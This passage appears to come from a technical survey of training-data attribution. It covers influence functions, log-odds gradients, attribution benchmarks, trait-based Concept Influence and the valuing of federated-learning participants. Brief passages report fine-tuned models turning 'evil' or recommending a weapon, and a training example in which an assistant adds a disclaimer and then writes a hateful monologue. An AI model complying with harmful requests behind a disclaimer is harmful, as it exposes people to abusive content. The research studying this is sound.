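The opposite problem affects examples that the model predicts well. Language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a token that the model gives probability p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to p are −1/p and −1/[p(1 − p)]. Both losses depend on the model's parameters only through p, so the chain rule gives

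$$\nabla\big(-\log p\big) = (1-p)\;\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks by a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. This factor is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so other things being equal, a token at p = 0.99 counts a fiftieth as much as one at p = 0.5. The log-odds gradient does not shrink in this way. Its length with respect to the model's raw output scores is always between 1 and √2.

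Suppose a document gives someone's birthplace and an arbitrary phone number. Once the model has learned the birthplace, that word adds almost nothing to the document's cross-entropy gradient, while the digits of the number may still add a lot. The gradient then mostly reflects the number.

A small gradient means that one more training step on the example would change the model little, but it doesn't measure how the model would perform if it had been trained without the example. In the two-parameter model from the discussion of retraining, a perfectly fitted example had a gradient of zero and a leave-one-out value of +6.

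### Tracing invented facts

To see how often these problems hide the right documents, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which teaches invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Since the model can't have met the facts before, the researchers know which documents support each one. The benchmark has two tasks:

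- **Function bindings.** Each fact concerns a made-up function that returns the same made-up value for every input. Documents explain the function in various styles, such as a tutorial or a cheat sheet. The query asks for its output in a wording, and for an input, that no document about the function uses.
- **Routing rules.** Each rule sends one kind of object, such as luggage, to one of two queues according to a single property. The query describes a new object with a new combination of properties.

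The main tests used 50 facts and 200 queries. For a fact with N supporting documents, recall is the share of those documents that a method ranks in its top N. A random ranking would have a recall of 0.02 without distractors.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, larger projection | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
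| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Plain dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These results are for function bindings. As with duplicates, low scores are reasonable when many documents teach the same fact. But every fact in a test has the same number of documents, and recall measures only whether documents about the right function rank above those about other functions.

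Redundancy only partly explains the decline. TRAK's recall fell much less when its projection had 126,976 dimensions instead of 4,000. Fine-tuning also took about 1,000 steps regardless of the number of documents, so the model trained on each document 200 times when each fact had one document and four times when each had 50.

BM25, a search formula from the 1990s, uses no information about the model. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this benchmark is unusually easy for BM25 because the made-up function names are very rare words. BM25 needs only seconds on an ordinary processor, whereas computing EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores for 5,000 documents took 39 hours on a GPU.

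### Look-alike distractors

In a harder version, the researchers paired every document with a one-line distractor that copied the query's wording exactly and ended in the same value, but named a different function. TRAK's recall was then at most 0.01 for any number of documents, and EK-FAC's average fell from 0.59 to 0.06. BM25 still averaged 0.96.

The factor 1 − p accounts for much of TRAK's failure. TRAK multiplies each document's score by the document's average 1 − p. This average was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors, which the model predicted poorly, and between 0.007 and 0.009 for the supporting documents, so the factor alone gave the distractors an advantage of roughly 20 to 1 or more.

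Models trained without any distractors answered the queries at least as accurately as models trained with them, so there is no sign that the distractors helped by showing the model how to complete a sentence of that form. Rankings that list the distractors as the most helpful documents therefore do not match the effect of leaving them all out.

### Log-odds gradients and the highest-scoring tokens

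Yu and colleagues tried two changes: using log-odds gradients without the factor 1 − p, and scoring a document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all its tokens. The table shows recall averaged over different numbers of documents per fact.

| Task | Method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
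| Functions | Plain dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions | TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Functions with distractors | Plain dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | TrackStar | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Routing rules | Plain dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
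| Routing rules | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Routing rules | TrackStar | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Without distractors, changing the loss alone raised recall on the function task from 0.07 to 0.99 even for the plain dot product, which ignores curvature. Low recall on this task therefore had little to do with how well each method approximated the Hessian. Most research on making influence functions more accurate tries to improve that approximation.

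With distractors, log-odds gradients still did badly when averaged over all tokens. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a supporting document about 240, so averaging shrinks the contribution of one important token 20 times as much in the supporting document. Adding up the token scores instead gave recalls of 0.85 for the dot product and 0.99 for EK-FAC. Taking the top ten tokens also avoids the problem. TrackStar still did badly, perhaps because its scaling to unit length favours short texts, though the researchers didn't test that explanation.

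Switching from cross-entropy to log-odds raised one document about a routing rule from 1,499th to 12th out of 1,500. The document's highest-scoring tokens had been the names of the items, but with log-odds they were the words for the two queues, which are the possible answers to the query.

Routing rules remained difficult, and no gradient method came near BM25's perfect recall. The best number of tokens also differed between tasks, and a user who doesn't already know the right documents has no direct way to choose that number. The influence function's derivation no longer justifies the log-odds score as an estimate, because the model was trained on cross-entropy. Retraining is needed to test whether the score predicts the effect of removing documents.

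### Withholding grammar and facts

Sindlinger and colleagues removed real knowledge from the training data, whereas CATT adds invented knowledge to a finished model. They trained pairs of GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair saw all the data, and the other saw everything except sentences with a chosen property. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked whether the highest-ranked sentences had the property.

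Four of the properties were grammatical:

- **Quantifiers after "there".** English allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars".
- **Reflexive pronouns.** The pronoun has to agree, as in "The boy hurt himself".
- **Wh-islands.** A question can begin "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?"
- **Negative polarity items.** Words such as "anymore" need a negative or similar context, as in "I'm not playing anymore".

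The other tests were about facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital. For these, the researchers removed sentences that mentioned both names in the fact, along with many that mentioned only one.

Removing sentences with negative polarity items from the training data lowered the largest model's accuracy on these items from 86 to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Facts were much harder to remove. Among facts with enough support in the data, accuracy fell only from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent for a model trained on a general collection of texts, and from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent for one trained on Wikipedia. The full model got right only 52 facts that the filtered model got wrong in the first case, and 261 in the second.

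To isolate the property, the researchers ranked sentences by their score for the correct version of a query minus their score for an incorrect version. With the best method, up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property for "there" with quantifiers, 51 per cent for wh-islands and negative polarity items, and 30 per cent for reflexives. For facts, the share was at most 35 per cent on the general collection and 26 per cent on Wikipedia.

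K-FAC did best on all four kinds of grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity without a curvature correction was consistently worst. BM25 found reflexives perfectly, as expected, since the two versions differ only in a word like "himself". It matched the best gradient method on wh-islands but did worse on everything else, so its success on CATT does not extend to every kind of query.

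Queries don't ordinarily come with an incorrect version. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts, wh-islands and "there" with quantifiers, but it was not enough for reflexives or negative polarity items.

### The off-target sentences

Most of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highly but that lacked the grammatical property were still related to it. For the query "The boy hurt himself", a related sentence would be "The boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to the subject. For queries with a negative polarity item, the high-ranking sentences included some with only a negation or only a polarity item. About 30 per cent of the sentences with polarity items contained a different item from the one in the query.

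For facts on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Others made the same kind of statement about something else. For example, a query about the capital of France could bring up a sentence about the capital of Germany.

Most of these sentences do not state the fact, but a model may learn which city goes with which country partly from how often the names appear and partly from how such sentences usually end. Sindlinger and colleagues did not test this by removing the off-target sentences from the training data, but they cite a concurrent study by William Dai and others that ran a similar test for grammar. Across 15 grammatical phenomena, removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number of random sentences.

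### Asking about a trait instead of a text

A surprising example may also be ranked correctly for a query that doesn't capture what the person wants to know. The query is usually the loss on a particular piece of text, which depends on every word in it. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a vindictive answer may therefore find training examples that influenced the answer's vocabulary rather than its tone.

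*Concept Influence* replaces the loss on the query with the strength of a trait inside the model. Researchers first find a direction v in the activations of one layer that corresponds to the trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. The score is then

$$\nabla_\theta\big(v \cdot a(x)\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where a(x) is the layer's activations on a test input x. Everything except the query's gradient is the same as in an ordinary influence function.

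In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and its answer also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech law. When the training data was grouped by topic, ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to topics such as legal terms and tax relief, while the new scores were highest for topics such as criminality and conspiracy theories.

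This example could be lucky, so the retraining results are stronger evidence. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each was harmless, and the other half was harmful material such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples by their estimated contribution to the evil trait, removed part of the data and trained again. On all four datasets, the trait changed more predictably when they ranked examples with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make the model considerably more evil than training on everything.

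A much simpler score measures how strongly each training example activates the direction v. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. The simpler score worked well when the training data resembled the trait, but it sometimes failed on a dataset of arithmetic mistakes, which do not look evil even though training on them can affect the trait.

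### Relevant texts that have little effect

A ranking can be misleading even when its top examples resemble the query. *LoRIF* tested this on OLMo-3-7B with RepSim, which ranks training examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them are to its representation of the query. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the relevance of RepSim's top examples at 2.83 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.49 for LoGRA's. But RepSim's tail-patch score, the rise in the query's probability after one more training step on the top examples, was 0.144 percentage points, compared with 0.546 for LoGRA. *LoRIF*'s own method scored highest on both measures, with a relevance of 3.04 and a tail-patch score of 0.986 percentage points.

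The comparison favours gradient methods because they select examples whose gradients would lower the query's loss, and a training step follows those gradients. Retraining from the beginning is a fairer test. Yu and colleagues did this with mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter language model, which they fine-tuned on about 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples. They chose 50 facts that the model had learned, and annotations identified 11,522 training examples that stated one of them. They therefore removed that many examples according to each ranking and fine-tuned the model again. Models retrained with nothing removed got 86 per cent of the 50 facts right on average.

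| Examples removed | Share of annotated examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts, points | Drop on similar facts, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| Plain dot product | 8% | 7 | 3.1 |
| Plain dot product, log-odds | 17% | 22 | 8.4 |
| TRAK | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK without the factor 1 − p | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
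| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 | 15.3 |

Removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest with log-odds gradients lowered accuracy by 44 points, while removing every example that stated the facts lowered it by 9. Only about a quarter of the highest-ranked examples stated one of the facts, so a reader checking them by hand would probably have judged most of them to be wrongly ranked.

The last column gives accuracy on different facts of the same kinds, such as other people's birthplaces if one of the 50 facts was a birthplace. This accuracy also fell, while accuracy on facts of other kinds changed by at most 4 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that some of the highest-ranked examples taught the model how to answer a certain kind of question. The pretrained model may already have contained much of the information and needed fine-tuning mainly to produce it in the right form, which would explain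 why the statements themselves mattered so little.

Log-odds gradients also led to larger drops for all three gradient methods in the experiment, which supports using them outside CATT. Scoring only the top ten tokens made little further difference.

### Checking a surprising example

Retraining showed that the unexpected examples mattered as a group, but not that any particular one did. *LoRIF* describes one training example that both LoRIF and LoGRA ranked first for many queries. In it, a user asks for a hateful monologue under the pretence of fiction, and the assistant considers the safety concerns, adds a disclaimer and complies. The queries were about other sensitive subjects, such as the effects of verbal abuse or a case of legal negligence. RepSim did not select this example for those queries.

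The researchers suggest that the model had learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying. That would be a real effect and important for safety. But an example with an unusually large gradient would also rank first for many unrelated queries, and the researchers found this one by searching for examples that did so. Agreement between LoRIF and LoGRA doesn't show which explanation is right, because neither method scales all gradients to the same length.

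Two quick checks would be to compare the example's gradient length with those of its neighbours, and to score the example against queries about arithmetic or cooking, where a habit of adding disclaimers should not matter. If it ranked first for those queries too, gradient size would be the likelier explanation. A direct test would be to rewrite the assistant's response as a refusal, fine-tune the model again with several seeds, and see whether the model's answers to the sensitive queries changed more than after rewriting a random example.

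## Valuing participants rather than examples

Hospitals that want to train a model together often can't share their patient records. Federated learning lets them keep the data where it is. A server sends the current model to every participant, each participant trains it on its own data, and the server averages the models that come back. The next round starts from that average. In the standard method, federated averaging, participants with more data get more weight. If participant i returns the parameters θᵢ and holds a share wᵢ of the data, the new model is

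$$\bar\theta = \sum_i w_i\theta_i.$$

The participants can be a very large number of phones or, in the cross-silo setting, a small group of organisations. Such a group may want to know what each member contributes so that it can divide payments, find bad data or prepare for a member to leave.

### Three ways to leave a participant out

The most direct method repeats the whole run without participant i:

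$$v_i = u(\text{all participants}) - u(\text{all except } i).$$

*Toward Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning* (2020) defines a participant's influence by leave-one-out and points out that this takes one full training rerun per participant, in which all the others must repeat their local training. As with single examples, a participant whose data duplicates another's gets a value near zero.

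A much cheaper method takes the participant out of the average in a single round:

$$\bar\theta_{-i} = \frac{\bar\theta - w_i\theta_i}{1 - w_i}, \qquad v_i = L(\bar\theta_{-i}) - L(\bar\theta),$$

where L is the loss on some test data. Dividing by 1 − wᵢ makes the remaining weights add up to 1 again. This takes one extra evaluation per participant and no training, but it misses the participant's effect on other rounds. The others began this round from a model that participant i had helped to train, and in later rounds they might make up for its absence.

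The third method replaces the extra evaluations with a slope:

$$v_i \approx \frac{w_i}{1-w_i}\,\nabla L(\bar\theta)^{\top}(\bar\theta - \theta_i).$$

In each round, computing the gradient-based value takes one gradient of the test loss and one dot product per participant. This value ignores the other rounds and the curvature of the test loss.

### An example with three participants

Suppose three participants with equal weights start from θ = 0 and return 1, 1 and 4, and the test loss is (θ − 2)²/2. Their average is 2, so the loss is zero. Without one of the first two, the average is 2.5 and the loss is 0.125. Without the third, the average is 1 and the loss is 0.5. Because the third participant's error offsets the others' errors, its leave-one-out value is four times that of either of them, even though its own model is the furthest from the target.

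The gradient method gives all three participants a value of zero because the test loss is flat at θ = 2. Zero is correct for a tiny change in any participant's weight, but not for removing a participant.

The Shapley value reverses the leave-one-out ranking because it also counts what a participant achieves alone. The third participant alone would move the model from 0 to 4, which is as far from the target as 0 is.

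The result also depends on how a method treats an absent participant. Some methods treat it as if it had returned the model unchanged, so the others' updates keep their original weights of one third. Removing the third participant then leaves the model at 2/3 instead of 1. The table gives both versions.

| Returned model | Leave-one-out, others re-averaged | Shapley, others re-averaged | Leave-one-out, absence means no change | Shapley, absence means no change |
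|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.854 | 0.056 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.854 | 0.056 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.292 | 0.889 | 1.333 |

Under the second convention, the Shapley value also ranks the third participant highest. Two papers that report "Shapley values of participants" may therefore disagree because they average differently.

### Why leave-one-out suits small groups

Most practical objections to leave-one-out retraining are weaker when valuing organisations than when valuing single examples. Valuing nine hospitals this way takes ten training runs, whereas computing their exact Shapley values takes 511, one for every possible group of hospitals.

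A participant's effect is also much larger than a single example's. Suppose a hospital's data is worth 2 points of accuracy and accuracy varies by 0.2 points between seeds. With five runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is 0.13 points, so the effect is easy to see. Measuring all nine values takes 50 runs, while measuring one example worth 0.001 points takes hundreds of thousands.

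The partners can also interpret the value easily, as the performance the model would lose if this hospital left. If they suspect that two hospitals can substitute for each other, they can check by removing each of the 36 possible pairs.

### Predicting the harm from a drop-out

Organisations would still prefer to learn this without any reruns. Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2025), in *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, tested whether scores from early rounds predict the harm when a participant drops out. Four participants trained image classifiers on unequal shares of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for 20 rounds. The researchers estimated Shapley values in the first two rounds by recombining the participants' updates, then removed one participant for the rest of the run.

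In all three set-ups, the participant with the highest score was the one whose departure did the most immediate harm. It also held the most data, so counting examples might have identified it just as well. The scores could be misleading lower in the ranking. When the labels were very unevenly distributed, one participant scored −0.056, which suggests that the model would perform better without it. But by the last round, its departure had done about as much harm as that of the top participant, which had scored +0.104.

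A follow-up, *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality* (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2026), divided CIFAR-10 differently. The participant with very unusual data had the lowest score, and the model did best when that participant dropped out. The order of the other three scores did not match how much each participant's dropping out harmed the model. In a more uneven division, the highest-scoring participant changed between the first and second rounds, as one participant's score rose from −0.026 to +0.049. Early scores therefore seem useful for spotting an outlier, but not for ranking the other participants.

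Timing explains part of the difficulty. In the 2025 tests, accuracy rose while a participant was present and fell back within a few rounds after it left. Taking part in the last two rounds helped the final model more than taking part in the first two. A score that adds up single-round values would give full credit for early contributions whose effect later faded.

These experiments also showed how the harm can be underestimated. When participants evaluate the model on their own data, the test data of any participant that drops out is lost too. On unevenly distributed data, this made the model look better than it was. A leave-one-out comparison with the same flaw would undervalue participants with unusual data, so the models trained with and without a participant must be evaluated on the same test set.

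### Weighting participants by their values

Values can also steer training while it is under way. *Influence-Oriented Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) turns leave-one-out losses into weights for averaging. Xie, Su and Mi (2026), in *Beyond Non-IID*, apply a similar idea to a learner that wants a model for its own users and has only a small sample of suitable data. In each round, the server:

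1. averages all the returned models, weighted by data size;
2. re-averages without each participant and measures the change in loss on the learner's sample;
3. gives more weight to participants whose removal raises the loss, and very little to the rest;
4. keeps the participants with the largest weights and averages their models again.

The tests on CIFAR-10 used 20 participants and kept five per round. When the participants had very different mixtures of classes, the method reached 92.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.4 for the best alternative and 68.3 for averaging five participants chosen at random. When the mixtures were similar, the method scored 85.5 per cent, slightly behind the best alternative at 86.8. It also lost narrowly in one test where only a few participants had the classes the learner needed and simply matching label distributions was enough.

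Ten test images were too few to value the participants reliably, but 50 worked almost as well as 2,000. A whole participant's effect can be large enough to show up on a few dozen test images.

Weighting participants by their leave-one-out values is not guaranteed to help, though. In the three-participant example, weights proportional to 0.125, 0.125 and 0.5 would move the average from 2 to 3 and raise the loss from 0 to 0.5. The third participant is worth keeping but should not get more weight, so the gradient method's zeros were the better guide for choosing weights.

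### The choice of test data

If the target in the example were 1 instead of 2, the third participant's value would fall from +0.5 to −0.5, and each of the others would have a value of 0.625. Whoever chooses the test data therefore has a lot of control over which participants look valuable. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the server may have no test data, or that its data may differ from what the participants hold.

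A participant's value also depends on which property of the model is measured. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) estimated Shapley values for three properties: tolerance of noisy data, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and fairness between groups. No participant ranked first on all three, and the three values were largely independent.

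One way to avoid a test set is to reward agreement. In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026), two participants earn a reward when their reports on the same task match, minus a penalty when their reports on different tasks match. A report can be a predicted label or the direction in which a participant wants to move a parameter. Honest work earns the most if a majority of participants are honest and the reports meet some conditions. But agreement doesn't measure contribution. All three participants in the example want to raise θ, so their directions agree perfectly and cannot show that the third offsets the other two.

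### Networks without a server

Some networks have no server. Each participant averages its model with its neighbours' models, so an update reaches the neighbours first, their neighbours a round later, and so on. There is no central average, so a participant can't be left out of one.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DICE*, add up the effects of an update on everyone it reaches. With the sign convention used here, the value of participant j's training batch z to its neighbour k is approximately

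$$\eta\, q_k\, W_{kj}\; \nabla L(\theta_k; \text{query})^{\top}\, \nabla L(\theta_j; z),$$

where η is the learning rate, q_k is the importance given to k's performance, and W_kj is the weight that k gives to j's model when averaging. This is a TracIn score multiplied by the strength of the connection. For participants further away, the formula multiplies the weights along each path and includes a factor I − ηH for each training step in between, as in unrolled differentiation. On a ring where everyone gives equal weight to themselves and their two neighbours, an update arrives next door at a third of its strength and two places away at a ninth, before curvature changes it further.

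The value of data therefore depends on its owner's position in the network. Zhu and colleagues gave the same batch to different participants and found that it had much more influence when the others weighted the recipient's model heavily. A payment based on these scores would partly reward participants for being well connected.

The estimates were checked by removing one participant's batch from one training step and measuring the effect on that participant and its neighbours. On a ring of 32 participants with 512 images each, the estimates closely matched the measured effects. In another network, most participants with randomly changed labels had estimates that stood out from those of their neighbours' other contacts. These checks cover one step at a time, so they do not show that the estimates would predict the result of retraining the whole network without a participant.

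### When the server cannot see the updates

The averaging methods described so far require someone to see each participant's update, but an update can reveal the data behind it, since attackers can sometimes reconstruct training examples from gradients. Secure aggregation prevents this by having participants disguise their updates so that the server learns only the sum.

The server then has only the model before the round, θ₀, and the average after it, θ̄, so it cannot compute any participant's leave-one-out value. Only participant i knows its weighted update, Uᵢ = wᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀), so only it can evaluate the model θ̄ − Uᵢ. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, object that this turns leave-one-out into self-evaluation. A participant whose payment depends on the score has a strong incentive to exaggerate it, and the server cannot check.

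They propose two scores that work with secure aggregation. The first, Fair-Private, averages the participant's effect when it leaves the full group and when it joins an empty one:

$$\alpha_i = \tfrac12\big[u(\bar\theta) - u(\bar\theta - U_i)\big] + \tfrac12\big[u(\theta_0 + U_i) - u(\theta_0)\big].$$

The server then rescales the scores to a fixed total. In the three-participant example, the shares are 17, 17 and 67 per cent, the same as the Shapley shares when an absent participant is treated as making no change. But participants still report their own scores.

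The second score, Everybody-Else, removes self-evaluation. Each participant j reports how much all the others add, both to j's update alone, u(θ̄) − u(θ₀ + Uⱼ), and to the starting model, u(θ̄ − Uⱼ) − u(θ₀). Participant i's score is the average of everyone else's reports, again rescaled. This average gives i's contribution more weight than any other participant's, because only i is covered by all of those reports.

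This is only a tendency, though. In the example, the shares become 29, 29 and 42 per cent. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues describe a case where three participants add 0, 1 and 2 to the utility but receive 0.75, 1 and 1.25, so the participant who adds nothing collects a quarter of the reward. They accept this in exchange for resistance to manipulation, arguing that a real free-rider would send noise rather than an obviously empty update.

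The resistance is also incomplete. Because the scores have a fixed total, a participant can raise its own share by understating what the others add. If the third participant in the example reports zero, its share grows from 42 to 50 per cent. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest replacing the average with a median or screening out suspicious reports.

The scores were tested on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, with nine participants. The table shows the scores' Spearman correlations with exact Shapley values, which were computed by retraining the model on the data of every group of participants.

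| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Everybody-Else | Fair-Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Brain scans | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Tissue samples | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The benchmark was the Shapley value, so the low correlations for leave-one-out do not mean that it failed to measure what would happen if a participant left. In a more practical test, participants had between 0 and 100 per cent of their labels randomised, and weighting updates by either new score gave a better model than equal weights or leave-one-out weights. In another, both scores identified a participant with deliberately flipped labels more often than leave-one-out did. All these tests assume that everyone has the same representative test set and reports honestly.

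### Paying sellers what their data is worth

Even if nobody can falsify the value itself, paying sellers according to it can encourage them to misreport their costs. These include collecting data and giving up privacy, and only the sellers know how high they are. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) considers a market that uses the reported costs to decide how much data to take from each seller.

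Suppose a buyer gains 10 from a dataset that seller A can supply at a cost of 5 and seller B at a cost of 6, and a second copy adds nothing. If both sellers report their costs honestly, the market buys from A. Without A, the buyer would still gain 10 by buying from B, so A's leave-one-out value is 0. If A is paid that amount, it loses 5. A can avoid the loss by claiming a cost of 7, and the market then buys from B, whose real cost is higher.

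Fan and colleagues prove the point for markets where the amounts can vary continuously. If seller j raises its reported cost ĉⱼ, the market takes less from j and adjusts what it takes from everyone else. At an honest report, the effect on j's profit is

$$\sum_{k \ne j} c_k\,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial \hat c_j},$$

where c_k is another seller's cost per unit and f_k is how much that seller shares. This is generally not zero, so j can gain by moving its report up or down. The reason is that the payment credits j with any change in the buyer's performance, including improvements from other sellers' data, but ignores what that data costs them. In a simulated market with three sellers, one with a true cost of 5 earned most by reporting 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments.

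The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule from auction theory corrects this by subtracting the other sellers' costs. In the example, everyone except A gains 10 with A present and 10 − 6 = 4 without A, so A receives 6. A makes a profit of 1 and cannot do better by lying. The payment is still a leave-one-out difference, but the utility is the welfare of everyone else instead of the model's performance. Computing the payments still requires finding the best outcome without each seller in turn.

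The remedy depends on knowing how much the buyers benefit. Fan and colleagues show that if buyers can misreport this benefit too, no payment rule can guarantee honest reporting and an efficient market while leaving nobody worse off and covering its own payments.

### What a published value gives away

Publishing values can undo the protection of secure aggregation. In the three-participant example, suppose an outsider knows the test loss, the average of 2 and the third participant's leave-one-out value of 0.5. A loss of 0.5 means the others' average is either 1 or 3, so the third participant must have returned 4 or 0. If the outsider knows all three participants' values, only two combinations of returned numbers are possible: 1, 1 and 4, or 3, 3 and 0. An outsider learns far less from one value when the model has millions of parameters, but can learn more by combining values from many rounds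 and test sets.

Fu and colleagues warn that a high or unusual value for an individual record can reveal that someone's data was in the training set, or that it was rare. The usual protection, differential privacy, adds random noise to hide the effect of any single record, but that effect is what a value measures. When the researchers changed one label in a set of handwritten digits, the largest change in any Shapley score ranged from 1 to more than 100 times the average score, depending on how they sampled the subsets. Noise large enough to hide such a change would obscure most of the scores.

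Capping the scores doesn't solve the problem. A low cap gives the most influential records the same score, and a high cap requires so much noise that most scores become uninformative.

Telling each owner only their own value is easier. If training was differentially private, a TracIn score computed from its checkpoints reveals little about anyone else's data. However, private training makes the scores less accurate. In a test on CIFAR-10, only about half of the 100 highest-scoring examples stayed in the top 100 under private training, although the scores still found wrong labels fairly well. The guarantee does not cover publishing the whole list, and it protects only single records. Hiding whether a hospital took part would require more noise, because a hospital's data changes the model far more than one patient's does.
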